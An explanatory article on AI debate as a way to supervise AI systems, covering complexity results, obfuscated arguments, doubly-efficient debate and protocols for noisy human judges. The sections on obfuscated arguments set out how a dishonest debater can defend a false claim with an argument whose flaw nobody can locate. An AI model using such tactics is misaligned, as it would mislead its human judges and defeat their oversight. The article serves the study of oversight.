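# Efficiency and stability assumptions in complexity-theoretic AI debate

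## Debate between AI systems as a computational problem

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a human judge picks the winner after examining only a small piece of the argument. Researchers study debate through experiments and through computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They have used the theory to prove that an honest debater can win under certain assumptions. Efficiency assumptions concern how much computation the honest debater needs, and stability assumptions concern how much small errors in parts of an argument can change its conclusion.

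The practical motive is the cost of human attention. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas in real laws and contracts have caused losses in the millions, so a supervisor has to be sure of every passage, but paying experts to read a whole contract closely for each training example is infeasible.

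### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge names the winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, with a model arguing against a copy of itself, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play Go. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

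*AI safety via debate* uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a statement that the judge can settle, without listing every consideration for and against each place. A debater who switches to a new destination partway through, such as Hawaii, loses, because switching concedes that the first answer was beaten. The full reason for the right answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose their moves well, just as a game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

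The 2018 paper reports one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to commit to a false label in advance. The debaters were search programs that had full access to the judge and played this tiny game almost perfectly. Much of what follows concerns debaters that cannot play this well.

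### What unlimited debaters can settle

Complexity theorists measure how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the length n of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, and in exponential time if the number grows like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, a machine would need a millisecond for n³ steps and about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ.

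The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where a "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if nobody knows how to find the proof quickly. For example, asking whether a number has a factor below one trillion is in NP, because the factor itself is the proof and one division checks it. Irving and colleagues match each class to a way of supervising AI. A person can teach a model to solve problems in P by supplying the right answers, and can supervise it on problems in NP by only checking the solutions it finds.

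An opponent extends the reach of the judge further. Write H for the judge's checking procedure and q for the question. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob one reply y, Alice wins under perfect play exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is some x for which every reply y still leaves the judge saying yes. More rounds give a longer alternation of "there is" and "for every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems that debate can settle are those in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. Deciding who wins a turn-limited game of Go from a given position is in PSPACE. So is simulating a physical system for exponentially many steps, as long as its state fits in polynomial memory.

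The proof uses a standard theorem that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as an alternating statement of this kind, with polynomially many rounds and a polynomial-time H. Alice chooses the "there is" moves and Bob the "for every" moves. If the statement is true, Alice can keep it true whatever Bob replies, so the judge says yes at the end. If it is false, Bob can likewise keep it false.

Counting primes illustrates the mechanism. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and claims four in 1–8 and three in 9–16. Four is right, so the lie must be in the upper half, and Bob points there. She splits that count into one prime in 9–12 and two in 13–16, and Bob points to 13–16. After two more splits she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 15 is prime,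 which the judge refutes by dividing 15 by three. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes n splits, and the judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test one number.

Bob, however, had to know at every division which half contained the error. For numbers of up to n bits, the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which for 200-bit numbers is again about 10³⁰. An honest Alice needs as many steps, because she has to open with the correct total. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Irving and colleagues presented their complexity results as analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in the doubly-efficient debate paper that the original framework requires an honest strategy that can simulate AI systems for an exponential number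 of steps.

The judge's workload is a smaller difficulty than the debaters'. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate the judge must read. In their basic construction, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer, Bob names one gate where he says she went wrong, and the judge checks only that gate. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, so a circuit of about a million gates requires reading 23 bits. They then proved that a number of bits logarithmic in the input length is enough for everything debate can efficiently decide, a class slightly wider than PSPACE because the judge's procedure may vary with the length of the input. These results still assume all-powerful debaters, and the open problem is on the debaters' side.

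### Human judgement as an oracle

In the theorems above, the judge is an algorithm. Nobody can write out an algorithm for a person's judgement of whether a study has "clear methodological flaws", so the later theory adds a human-judgement oracle. This is a function O that takes a question u, encoded as a string of bits, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. Any party can query O and receive the answer in one step, but no party can see how O reached it.

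The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan to search the literature, discard studies with clear flaws, keep randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. In the formal model, the plan is the program, the existing literature is the input, and each decision about whether a flaw is "clear" is a question to the oracle. A debater's query to the oracle represents the AI system predicting, from what it learned in training, what a person would answer. Only the judge's queries count as human labour, because an actual person has to answer them.

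The oracle is also the reason for having two debaters. A 1992 theorem established that a single all-powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true claim in PSPACE. But its proof translates the problem into algebra, and the checker then needs values of the computation at points that correspond to no yes-or-no question a person could answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the doubly-efficient debate paper that this theorem is false when the computation can consult a black box. The debate theorem still holds, because the two sides can alternate moves in the same way when H includes a call to the oracle.

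*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to use only one prover, partly because it objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Irving and colleagues had also worried about unequal strength, so they used the same network for both sides. This makes the debaters equal, but equality offers less protection than it seems to.

Two guarantees define success for a protocol, meaning a set of rules for the debate. Completeness is the guarantee that an honest defender of a correct answer wins. Soundness is the guarantee that a defender of a wrong answer loses, or gains little on average. In the version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues from 2023, a protocol has completeness c and soundness s, with c > ½ > s, if it meets two conditions:

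- when Alice's claim is true and she plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at least c, whatever Bob does;
- when her claim is false and Bob plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at most s, whatever Alice does.

Any fixed gap between c and s is enough, because repeating the debate widens it. If the honest side wins two debates in three, the majority result of 101 independent debates is wrong less than once in a thousand. This definition also limits the running time of the honest strategies, which the 2018 theorem did not.

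### Breaking a claim into a tree

Most debate protocols use decomposition, in which Alice splits a claim into subclaims, splits one of those again, and so on until she reaches claims a person can judge. The width q is the number of subclaims per split, and the depth d is the number of levels of splitting. Here is the caffeine question with q = 3 and d = 2.

- **Caffeine improves exam results in college students** (all must hold)
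  - The search found the relevant studies (all must hold)
    - The databases cover the field
    - The search terms fit the question
    - Every exclusion has a valid reason
  - Most of the selected studies show a benefit (most must hold)
    - Study 1 is sound and shows a benefit
    - Study 2 is sound and shows a benefit
    - Study 3 is sound and shows a benefit
  - The statistical analysis is right (all must hold)
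    - The model suits the design of the studies
    - The code implements the model
    - The reported figures match the output

The claims at the bottom are the leaves, and there are 3² = 9 of them. In general a tree has up to q^d leaves.

The rules in brackets are aggregators. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, define an aggregator as a simple procedure that takes a claim, its q subclaims and a yes or no for each, and returns a yes or no for the claim. If the answers to the subclaims are right, the output has to be the right answer for the claim. All parties agree on the procedure before the debate starts. It may turn down a decomposition that a person could not easily verify, even a valid one. The choice of rule matters a good deal. A single error in the branch on statistics brings down the whole conclusion, while one flawed study out of three favourable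 ones leaves the majority where it was. (Stability, the property that the later protocols require, is a measure of this difference.)

A tree with ten subclaims per split and six levels has a million leaves, yet a debate that follows one path from top to bottom states only 60 subclaims. Every computation also has a tree of width two. Its transcript, the full step-by-step record, is correct if both halves are correct, and each half splits in the same way, so a transcript of about a million steps has depth 20. Following one path can also greatly reduce how much the debaters write. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The complete human-readable record has a million steps, but a debater who writes out the 1,000 large steps, and then expands only the one that the opponent disputes, writes about 2,000.

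The simplest protocol built on such trees is recursive debate. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob picks an answer that he says is wrong, Alice splits that one, and they continue until they reach a leaf, where the judge decides. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one of her first-level answers must be wrong, because the aggregator would not have returned her conclusion from correct answers. The same holds at every level below, so a path of errors leads from the top of the tree to some false leaf, and Bob wins if he can follow it.

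### Obfuscated arguments

In the 2020 post *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that an honest debater often cannot find the flaw in a dishonest argument. They saw this in debates between people over physics questions, where a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument, one that both sides knew to be flawed although neither knew where the flaw was.

The standard example comes from cryptography. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, and suppose Alice falsely claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into q intervals and makes a subclaim for each, that it contains no factor of N. N is prime only if all q subclaims are true. When Bob picks an interval, she divides it into q smaller ones and repeats the claim for each.

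Bob can be confident that Alice is wrong because the Miller–Rabin primality test, a fast algorithm, shows that N is composite without producing a factor. The test relies on the fact that if N is prime and a is not a multiple of N, then a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. For example, if N = 15 and a = 2, then a^(N−1) is 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 15. This shows that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. The test is still quick for numbers with hundreds of digits.

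To win the debate, though, Bob has to pick an interval that contains a factor at each level, and at most two do. If he could do this efficiently, he could follow his own choices down the tree until the interval contained a single number, which would be a factor of N. For RSA-2048, a published challenge number of 617 digits, this would take 617 rounds with q = 10. An efficient winning strategy for Bob is therefore a fast factoring algorithm, and RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody has one. If Bob guesses instead, he will almost certainly end at a leaf where Alice's claim is true, and the judge will rule for her.

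Alice doesn't know the factors either, but she doesn't need them to lie, since dividing a range into intervals takes almost no computation. Refuting the lie is infeasible for any debater, so the central claim of 2018, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, fails here. Using the same network for both sides does not solve the problem, because an opponent as strong as Alice can't refute the lie either.

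Barnes and Christiano explain why it is dangerous, as a fix, to let Bob win by showing that some subclaim is false without saying which. If Bob presents his own argument, a proof that the primality test is reliable, Alice can likewise reply that she is sure some step is wrong but cannot tell which. A judge who accepts this reply from Bob has little reason to reject it from Alice, and an opponent can then defeat any long, correct argument without finding an error in it. The judge would need to check a great many individual steps to tell the honest argument from the dishonest one, because every step of the honest argument is right and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

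Barnes and Christiano concede that factoring is an easy case to spot. Bob could probably persuade a judge that finding factors is hard and checking the proof of a primality test is not, so Alice's failure to find an error in his proof is evidence, while his failure to find a factor is not. But the trick does not depend on number theory. To defend a false statement F, Alice can pick an unrelated statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is equally likely to be true or false, and assert both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false: the first if A is false, the second if A is true. To defend "A", she picks another such statement B and asserts "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false too, and which one depends on B. She can defend "A implies F" in the same way with a third statement. After two levels there are four statements,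 one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 levels there are about a million. This is a toy example, and real claims rarely come with a supply of such evenly balanced statements, but Barnes and Christiano thought they could build similar arguments, hard to distinguish from honest ones, for all the physics questions they had been studying.

Barnes and Christiano describe the hope that AI debaters, despite their limited computing power, would have internal representations good enough to guide them through exponentially large arguments, unpacking only the parts the judge needed to see. They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a randomized checker that may occasionally err. MA is much smaller than PSPACE, on the usual assumption that the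 two classes differ.

On their account, an argument deserves trust only if checking it at random would reveal a flaw. This can hold because the argument is small enough to search, or because its conclusion stays true unless many of its steps are wrong. Anyone designing a protocol for real AI systems must therefore decide how much the honest side has to compute, and in particular whether it has to produce the whole argument or only a path through it. They must also decide what form the argument has to take so that a debater who cannot locate the error can still win.

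## Doubly-efficient debate: winning by writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out her entire argument, down to steps that a person can judge, and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge examines only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 that an honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to work out the answer, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Their simplest theorems assume a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question. If the judge's answers vary, the theorems also require a limit on how sensitive the computation is to small changes in those answers.

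### Two kinds of efficiency

In a (P, V, q) protocol, the honest debaters run in time P, and the judge's procedure runs in time V and makes q queries to the human-judgement oracle. The dishonest debater has unlimited computation. If the judge is deterministic, the completeness is 1 and the soundness is 0, so the honest side always wins.

Doubly-efficient debate gets its name because both the honest debater and the judge have to be efficient. For the debater, P has to be polynomial in the length of the input. For the judge, V should grow at most in proportion to the length of the input and of a single question, and q should ideally be a fixed number, however long the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a protocol could satisfy the 2018 definition even if the honest debater had to try every possible solution to win, which no language model can do.

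Let M be the program that settles the question and T the number of steps it takes. M may be a plan in English, like the one for the caffeine studies. Some of its steps are questions to the oracle, and the debaters predict the oracle's answers. The theorems give running times up to a constant factor.

### Halving the computation

The first protocol suits computations that use little memory. A snapshot of M takes S bits and records M's memory and its place in the program at one moment. Alice claims that, on the given input, M reaches a final snapshot with the answer "yes" after T steps.

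1. Alice states the snapshot at the halfway point, after T/2 steps.
2. Bob says whether she is wrong about the first half or the second.
3. They do the same with the disputed half, then with a quarter, and so on, until the two snapshots in dispute are one step apart.
4. The judge checks whether one step of M leads from the earlier snapshot to the later one. If the step is a matter of human judgement, a person answers one question.

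(The protocol box in the paper sends the debate into the half that Bob did not dispute. The proof needs the disputed half, so this is a slip.)

An honest Alice runs M once and reports the true snapshots, so every step is correct, whichever one Bob disputes. If Alice is lying, Bob runs M himself and compares her midpoint with the real one. He disputes the first half if they differ and the second half if they agree, so the disputed stretch always begins at a correct snapshot and ends at a false one. After log₂ T rounds, that stretch is a single step, and the judge can see the error. Bob runs M for T/2 steps, then T/4, then T/8, and so on, for a total of less than T steps.

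In the prime-counting debate, Bob needed an exponential number of steps to know which half contained the error. Here he only needs to run M, which takes T steps.

Each honest debater needs time T log T. The logarithm arises because a position in a memory of T cells takes log₂ T bits to write down. The judge needs time S log T, since there are log₂ T snapshots to read. This is a problem when M reviews a long document such as a contract, because every snapshot contains the document, and the debate was meant to spare the judge from reading it.

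### One disputed step

Cross-examination makes the snapshots unnecessary. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported the idea in *Writeup*, based on research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as letting the debaters and the judge question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another, and letting the judge look up selected parts of the record without reading the rest. Separate copies of a language model are easy to make, because a developer can ask the same model again with the earlier messages removed. Lying is harder for a debater whose copies have to agree with one another. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions.

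The resulting protocol has three steps, and with a predictable judge it uses only the permission to look things up:

1. Alice writes out the complete transcript of M, one entry for each of its T steps.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks the one that Bob named, asking a person at most one question.

If Alice's transcript is the true one, every entry passes this check. If her answer is false, her transcript must differ from the true one somewhere, and Bob finds the first difference by running M and comparing. He has to choose the first because later false entries may follow correctly from earlier ones. Suppose a contract lists payments of 300, 500 and 200, so the true running totals are 300, 800 and 1,000. Alice wants a total of 1,100 and writes 300, 900 and 1,100. A judge who checked only her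 last entry would rule for her, since 900 + 200 = 1,100. If Bob points to the 900, the judge can see that it is wrong, since the entry before it is true and 300 + 500 = 800. Every false transcript has an entry that fails the check, because a transcript in which every entry followed from the earlier ones would be the true one.

Each debater again needs time T log T. If the longest question to the oracle has l bits, the judge needs time l log T, and M's memory use no longer matters.

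### A computation of a million steps

Suppose M checks a contract of 10,000 words for conflicts between clauses. The contract has 300 clauses, which form 44,850 pairs, and for each pair M asks whether a lawyer would say that the two clauses conflict. Each question, with the text of both clauses, takes about 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. The other steps are mechanical, such as looking up defined terms and cross-references, and they bring the total to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. M needs 500,000 bits of memory, roughly the length of the contract. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are these:

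| Procedure | Work for each honest debater | What the judge's procedure reads | Questions to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer answers every question | None | All 44,850 pairs of clauses | 44,850 |
| Debate by halving | About 21 million operations | 20 snapshots, 10 million bits | At most 1 |
| Debate with a full transcript | About 21 million operations | About 80,000 bits, mostly addresses | At most 1 |

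The 21 million operations are 2²⁰ steps multiplied by 20 to account for bookkeeping. A lawyer who spent two minutes on each of the 44,850 questions would need about 1,500 hours, or 37 working weeks. In the debate with a full transcript, the lawyer reads only one pair of clauses. If Bob disputes a mechanical step instead, software can settle it without anyone reading a clause.

The saving depends on Bob. If Alice has hidden a single conflict and nobody points the judge to it, checking 1,000 pairs at random will find it about 2% of the time. Cleverer questioning of Alice doesn't remove the difficulty. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover protocol can work for every computation that relies on an oracle. When the output depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. *How to Avoid Debate* starts from their result, and its single-prover protocols for an unstructured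 oracle therefore cover only computations whose output stays the same even if some fraction ε of the answers are wrong. The number of questions grows as 1/ε. The contract check does not qualify, since one wrong answer in 44,850 reverses its result.

### Solutions that Alice has to find

So far, M has been fixed in advance. Often the user has only a question and wants the AI system to find a solution as well as defend it. Complexity theorists call such a solution, together with whatever is needed to check it, a witness. In this case, Alice first states a witness w, and the debaters then argue as before over the transcript of a program M that checks w.

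In the caffeine example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine improves learning, and request a plan for answering the question, a justification of each step, and the plan's execution. The plan and the justification are the witness. M consists of two instructions: confirm that every step of the plan is clearly correct, then carry out the plan.

If the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice gives a valid witness and the true transcript, and she wins. If it is "no", every witness fails M's check. Bob does not have to search through possible witnesses or find a better plan. He only has to run M on the one that Alice chose. The costs are the same as without a witness. (The theorem as printed gives the debaters' time as T, but its proof relies on the earlier protocol and its cost of T log T.)

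These running times are for debaters who already have the witness, and finding it may take far longer than checking it. If Alice believes the right answer but can't find a witness for it, the theorem doesn't help her and she loses. The kind of witness she needs also depends on whether the answer is "yes" or "no". A contract that satisfies a client's requirements can be its own witness, with a justification attached. To show that no such contract exists, Alice would need a checkable proof of impossibility, and there may be no short one.

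### Why an obfuscated argument fails here

To defend her false claim that N is prime in recursive debate, Alice only has to support her assertion about the interval that Bob picks. In a full transcript, every entry has to follow from earlier ones by a single step of M, so she has to support everything she asserts. If M tries every divisor up to the square root of N, the transcript for RSA-2048 has about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, too many for Alice to write. If M is the Miller–Rabin test with its random choices fixed beforehand, she can write the transcript easily, but Bob can run the same test and find the first entry where their transcripts differ.

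The argument built from evenly balanced statements fails in the same way. Alice asserts "A" and "A implies F" without knowing which is false. In a full transcript, she would have to derive each from steps a person can judge. At least one derivation would contain a false step, and Bob would find it by checking the steps in order.

In the recursive debate, Alice wrote little while Bob had to search the whole tree. When Alice writes out a full transcript, her writing and Bob's checking both grow with T. Even if she has unlimited computing power to choose the most misleading transcript, it has only T entries, and Bob can check each of them. The theorem can therefore allow the liar unlimited computing power while limiting the honest side's. A full transcript also meets one of Barnes and Christiano's two conditions for trusting an argument, that it is small enough to search.

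### The length of a human-checkable argument

The protocol requires an argument for the answer that a person could verify by reading all of it, given enough time, and that is short enough for an AI system to write out in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and a limitation. They relate their protocols to process-based feedback, in which people supervise the steps of an AI system's reasoning as well as its result. Debate reduces the number of steps that people have to look at, but the AI system must still be able to write out all of them.

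In the contract example, a more thorough check means more work for the debaters, but the human still answers only one question. The program above compares clauses two at a time, so it misses a loophole that depends on three clauses together. Checking every group of three takes 4.5 million questions, and every group of four takes 331 million. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for the state of New York. He gained enormous power through a few well-placed phrases that the legislators who sponsored and passed the laws did not understand. A debate about such a law protects the public only if M checks the combination of phrases that does the damage. The theorem guarantees that the debate gives the same answer as M, so if M asks too few questions and gives a wrong answer, neither debater can correct it within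 the rules.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares the two styles of debate for software. One AI system has written a large change to a program, and another reviews it. In a recursive debate, the reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on one input, and the coder traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one call to a library, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

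With a full transcript, the coder has to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism before the reviewer makes it. The documentation has to cover the library version and every similar fact for every function, although the judge will look at one of these facts at most. The paper calls this "a significant sacrifice" compared with recursive debate.

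*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to argue that whatever AI systems do can be broken into steps humans can judge. Under this widely held thesis, a standard model of a computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human thought and AI systems are both computations, so a human-style version of an AI system's reasoning should be at most polynomially longer. As the post acknowledges, this is little comfort in practice. An argument of 10,000 steps would grow to 100 million if the human version's length were the square of the AI version's, and to a trillion if it were the cube.

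A model may also know something because it has absorbed a pattern from a very large number of examples. It can apply the pattern instantly, but a justification that a person could check might be as long as the training data. Similarly, someone with long exposure to a language may reliably judge that a sentence sounds wrong, but nobody could write down the supporting evidence, which is scattered over years of reading. Doubly-efficient debate cannot use this kind of knowledge unless the human judge shares it.

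The post shows that obfuscation returns under the obvious remedy, which is to write a short argument in steps that make sense to AI systems and expand only the step that Bob disputes. Two levels of argument are enough for this to happen, because some steps in the short argument may be questions that neither debater can answer, and Alice can fill in whatever answers she wants. If one of a thousand such steps is false, Bob has to expand all thousand to find it, so the short argument no longer saves any work.

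The post explores a possible solution in which Bob tests whether anyone can answer the kind of question Alice relies on. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own. He then gives the product to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate and asks which intervals contain a factor. If the copy fails to answer correctly, Bob may continue the debate on his question instead of hers, and he wins because he knows the factors. This works only if Bob can make up questions whose answers he knows and Alice's copy can't tell them from the real ones.

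The first requirement fails for some problems, such as proof-of-work puzzles, where the solver looks for a number that gives a prescribed output when combined with the puzzle and put through a cryptographic hash function. Creating such a puzzle together with its solution is also infeasible, so Bob has nothing to test Alice with. The post leaves open which problems the method can handle.

### Few bits read, much work done

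In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages together, to be sure of the right answer. The measure excludes the length of the messages and the work of producing them.

In their bound of log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, Alice's list of gate values amounts to a full transcript of the computation. The judge reads log₂(s) bits to learn which gate Bob disputes, one bit for the value Alice gave that gate, and two for the values of its inputs. Alice has to evaluate all s gates, and Bob has to check them. Both can do this for a million gates, so at that size the judge and the debaters are all efficient.

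Applying the same construction to the judge gives the more general result that a logarithmic number of bits is enough for everything debate can efficiently decide. After any debate whose judge runs in polynomial time, Alice writes out every gate of a circuit that runs the judge's procedure on the record of the debate. Bob names one gate, and a second judge checks only that gate. If the input has n bits and the first judge's circuit has n³ gates, the second judge reads 3 log₂(n) + 3 bits, which is 63 for an input of a million bits.

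The converse also holds. A judge who reads a·log₂(n) bits, for some constant a, can reach only about n^a different places in the record, whatever the debaters write. The debaters can leave out every round the judge could never read, which makes the debate polynomially long, and a table of polynomial size can describe the judge. The problems that debate can decide when the judge reads logarithmically many bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, where the judge's table may differ for each input length.

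Judges cannot do much better than this. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge might have to read any one of them, which requires at least log₂ n reads, or about 20 for a million bits. A judge who chooses at random where to look and accepts a one-in-three error rate still needs log₂(n) − 3. Proving that some problem in NP needs even log₂(n) + 6 reads would show that its circuits have at least 8n gates, while the best lower bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

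But the number of bits the judge reads doesn't measure how much work the debaters do. A judge could settle the prime-counting debate for 200-bit numbers by reading a few dozen bits, and the honest debater would still have to do exponential work. The characterisation of PSPACE/poly assumes that the debaters can do this work. The number of bits also doesn't measure how many human judgements are needed. Software can check a gate by looking up a row in a small table, whereas a single question about two clauses of a contract takes thousands of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems how many bits the judge must read when the debaters have limited computing power, and how questions about human values would change the total.

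## Noisy human judgement and the Lipschitz condition

The guarantee that a debate needs at most one question to a person depends on a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question. Real people disagree, so in the ICML 2024 version of the doubly-efficient debate paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model an answer as picking a person at random and asking them. The oracle O returns "yes" to each question with some probability, independently for every query. A program M is valid for a question if it outputs "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is "yes" and below 1/3 when it is "no".

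Very small errors can now change the verdict. The contract check asks about 44,850 pairs of clauses and passes the contract only if no pair conflicts. A sound contract always passes if lawyers never see a conflict where there is none, but if they wrongly see a conflict in one of every 44,850 pairs on average, it passes with probability (1 − 1/44,850)^44,850, or about 37%. Nobody would notice an error probability of 1/T in a single answer, but over T answers it is enough to reverse the result.

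Noise also breaks the protocol in which Bob names a wrong entry. Suppose nine lawyers in ten would see a conflict between two clauses. If Alice wants the contract to pass, she can write "no conflict", since one lawyer in ten would agree with her. If she does this for every pair of clauses where most lawyers would see a conflict, she produces a transcript that M could have produced, but only with a tiny probability. In the protocol for noisy judges, Alice instead states a probability for each answer, and the answer is drawn at random using that probability.

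### The Lipschitz constant

The theorem for noisy judges needs a limit on how far small errors can add up. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x and every other oracle O′,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|,

where M^O is M run with answers from O, and the maximum is over all questions z. In words, if no answer probability moves by more than δ, the probability that M outputs "yes" moves by less than Kδ. K describes the whole computation at once, whereas ρ-stability, a related condition in prover–estimator debate, applies at each split of a claim.

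Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that any practical estimate of what people would say contains small errors, so there is little point in accurately running a computation when such errors can change the result. They compare two statistics on a yes-or-no question put to a whole population. A few wrong answers hardly affect the share who say "yes", but a single wrong answer changes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even.

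K never has to be much larger than T. Suppose M runs twice, once with each oracle, and the same random number determines each answer in both runs. If the oracles' answer probabilities differ by at most δ, the runs receive different answers at any given step with probability at most δ, so the chance that they differ anywhere in T steps is at most Tδ.

A chain of T judgements that must all hold reaches this limit. If the judge is certain to say "yes" to each, M outputs "yes" with probability 1. If each probability drops to 1 − δ, M outputs "yes" with probability (1 − δ)^T, which is about 1 − Tδ for small δ, so K is about T.

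A large majority vote is very different. Suppose the answers are independent and each is "yes" with probability 0.9. The majority is then almost certain to be "yes", and it stays that way until the probability falls to about 0.5. Just below 0.5, it is almost certain to be "no". Lowering each answer's probability by about 0.4 therefore changes the probability of a "yes" majority by nearly 1, so K is about 1/0.4 = 2.5, however many people vote. K is larger for closer votes. It is about 10 when each answer is "yes" with probability 0.6, and about 0.8√T when a vote of T people is almost evenly split.

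### A debate over probabilities

In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice claims that M outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes it. They set a precision d = 150K, rounded up, and go through the T steps of M in order. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry in the transcript is 1, given the earlier entries that it depends on.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
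3. The entry is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks Alice has broken the rules, for instance by misstating the probability.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge collects r = 192d² log 100 answers to the question at that step. Alice loses if the share of "yes" answers differs from her probability by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise she wins. If the step is mechanical, software checks it instead, as before. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict.

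The separate copies matter in the second step. As long as one of the two numbers is uniformly random and independent of the other, the fractional part of their sum is also uniformly random, so Alice can't pick convenient answers and Bob can't pick inconvenient ones.

In the caffeine meta-analysis, M tells the debaters to leave out any study with clear methodological flaws. For each study, Alice sets out the relevant text and states how likely a person is to say that it has such a flaw. Suppose she says 3/4 for one trial. The random number is 0.3, which is below 3/4, so she records a flaw and leaves the trial out. Bob expects only half of all raters to see a flaw, so he stops the debate. The raters then read the text about this trial and say whether it contains a clear methodological flaw. They don't judge the other studies or whether caffeine improves learning. Alice wins the whole debate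 if close to three-quarters of the raters see a flaw, and Bob wins if only half do.

Bob's complaint is about the 3/4, and it would be just as valid if the random number had been 0.9 and the trial had stayed in.

### Why the honest side wins

An honest Alice estimates each probability by simulating the judge's answer many times, until she is very likely to be within 1/(8d) of the true value. If Bob lets her finish, the debate runs as M would with a slightly different judge, whose answer probabilities are all within 1/d of the real ones. By the Lipschitz condition, this difference changes the probability of the right verdict by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. Bob gains little by stopping her, because she passes the judge's check with probability above 49/50. After allowing for unlucky samples, she wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², which is about 0.63.

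When the right answer is "no", an honest Bob makes his own estimate at each step and stops the debate if Alice's figure differs from his by 1/(2d) or more. Alice can misstate every probability slightly and probably not be stopped. If she is wrong by 3/(4d) or more, Bob almost certainly stops her and the judge almost certainly rules for him. Smaller errors leave every answer probability within 1/d of the truth, so together they raise her chance of winning by less than 1/150, however much computing power she uses to choose them. Her chance of winning is therefore at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5, where the last two terms allow for unlucky samples.

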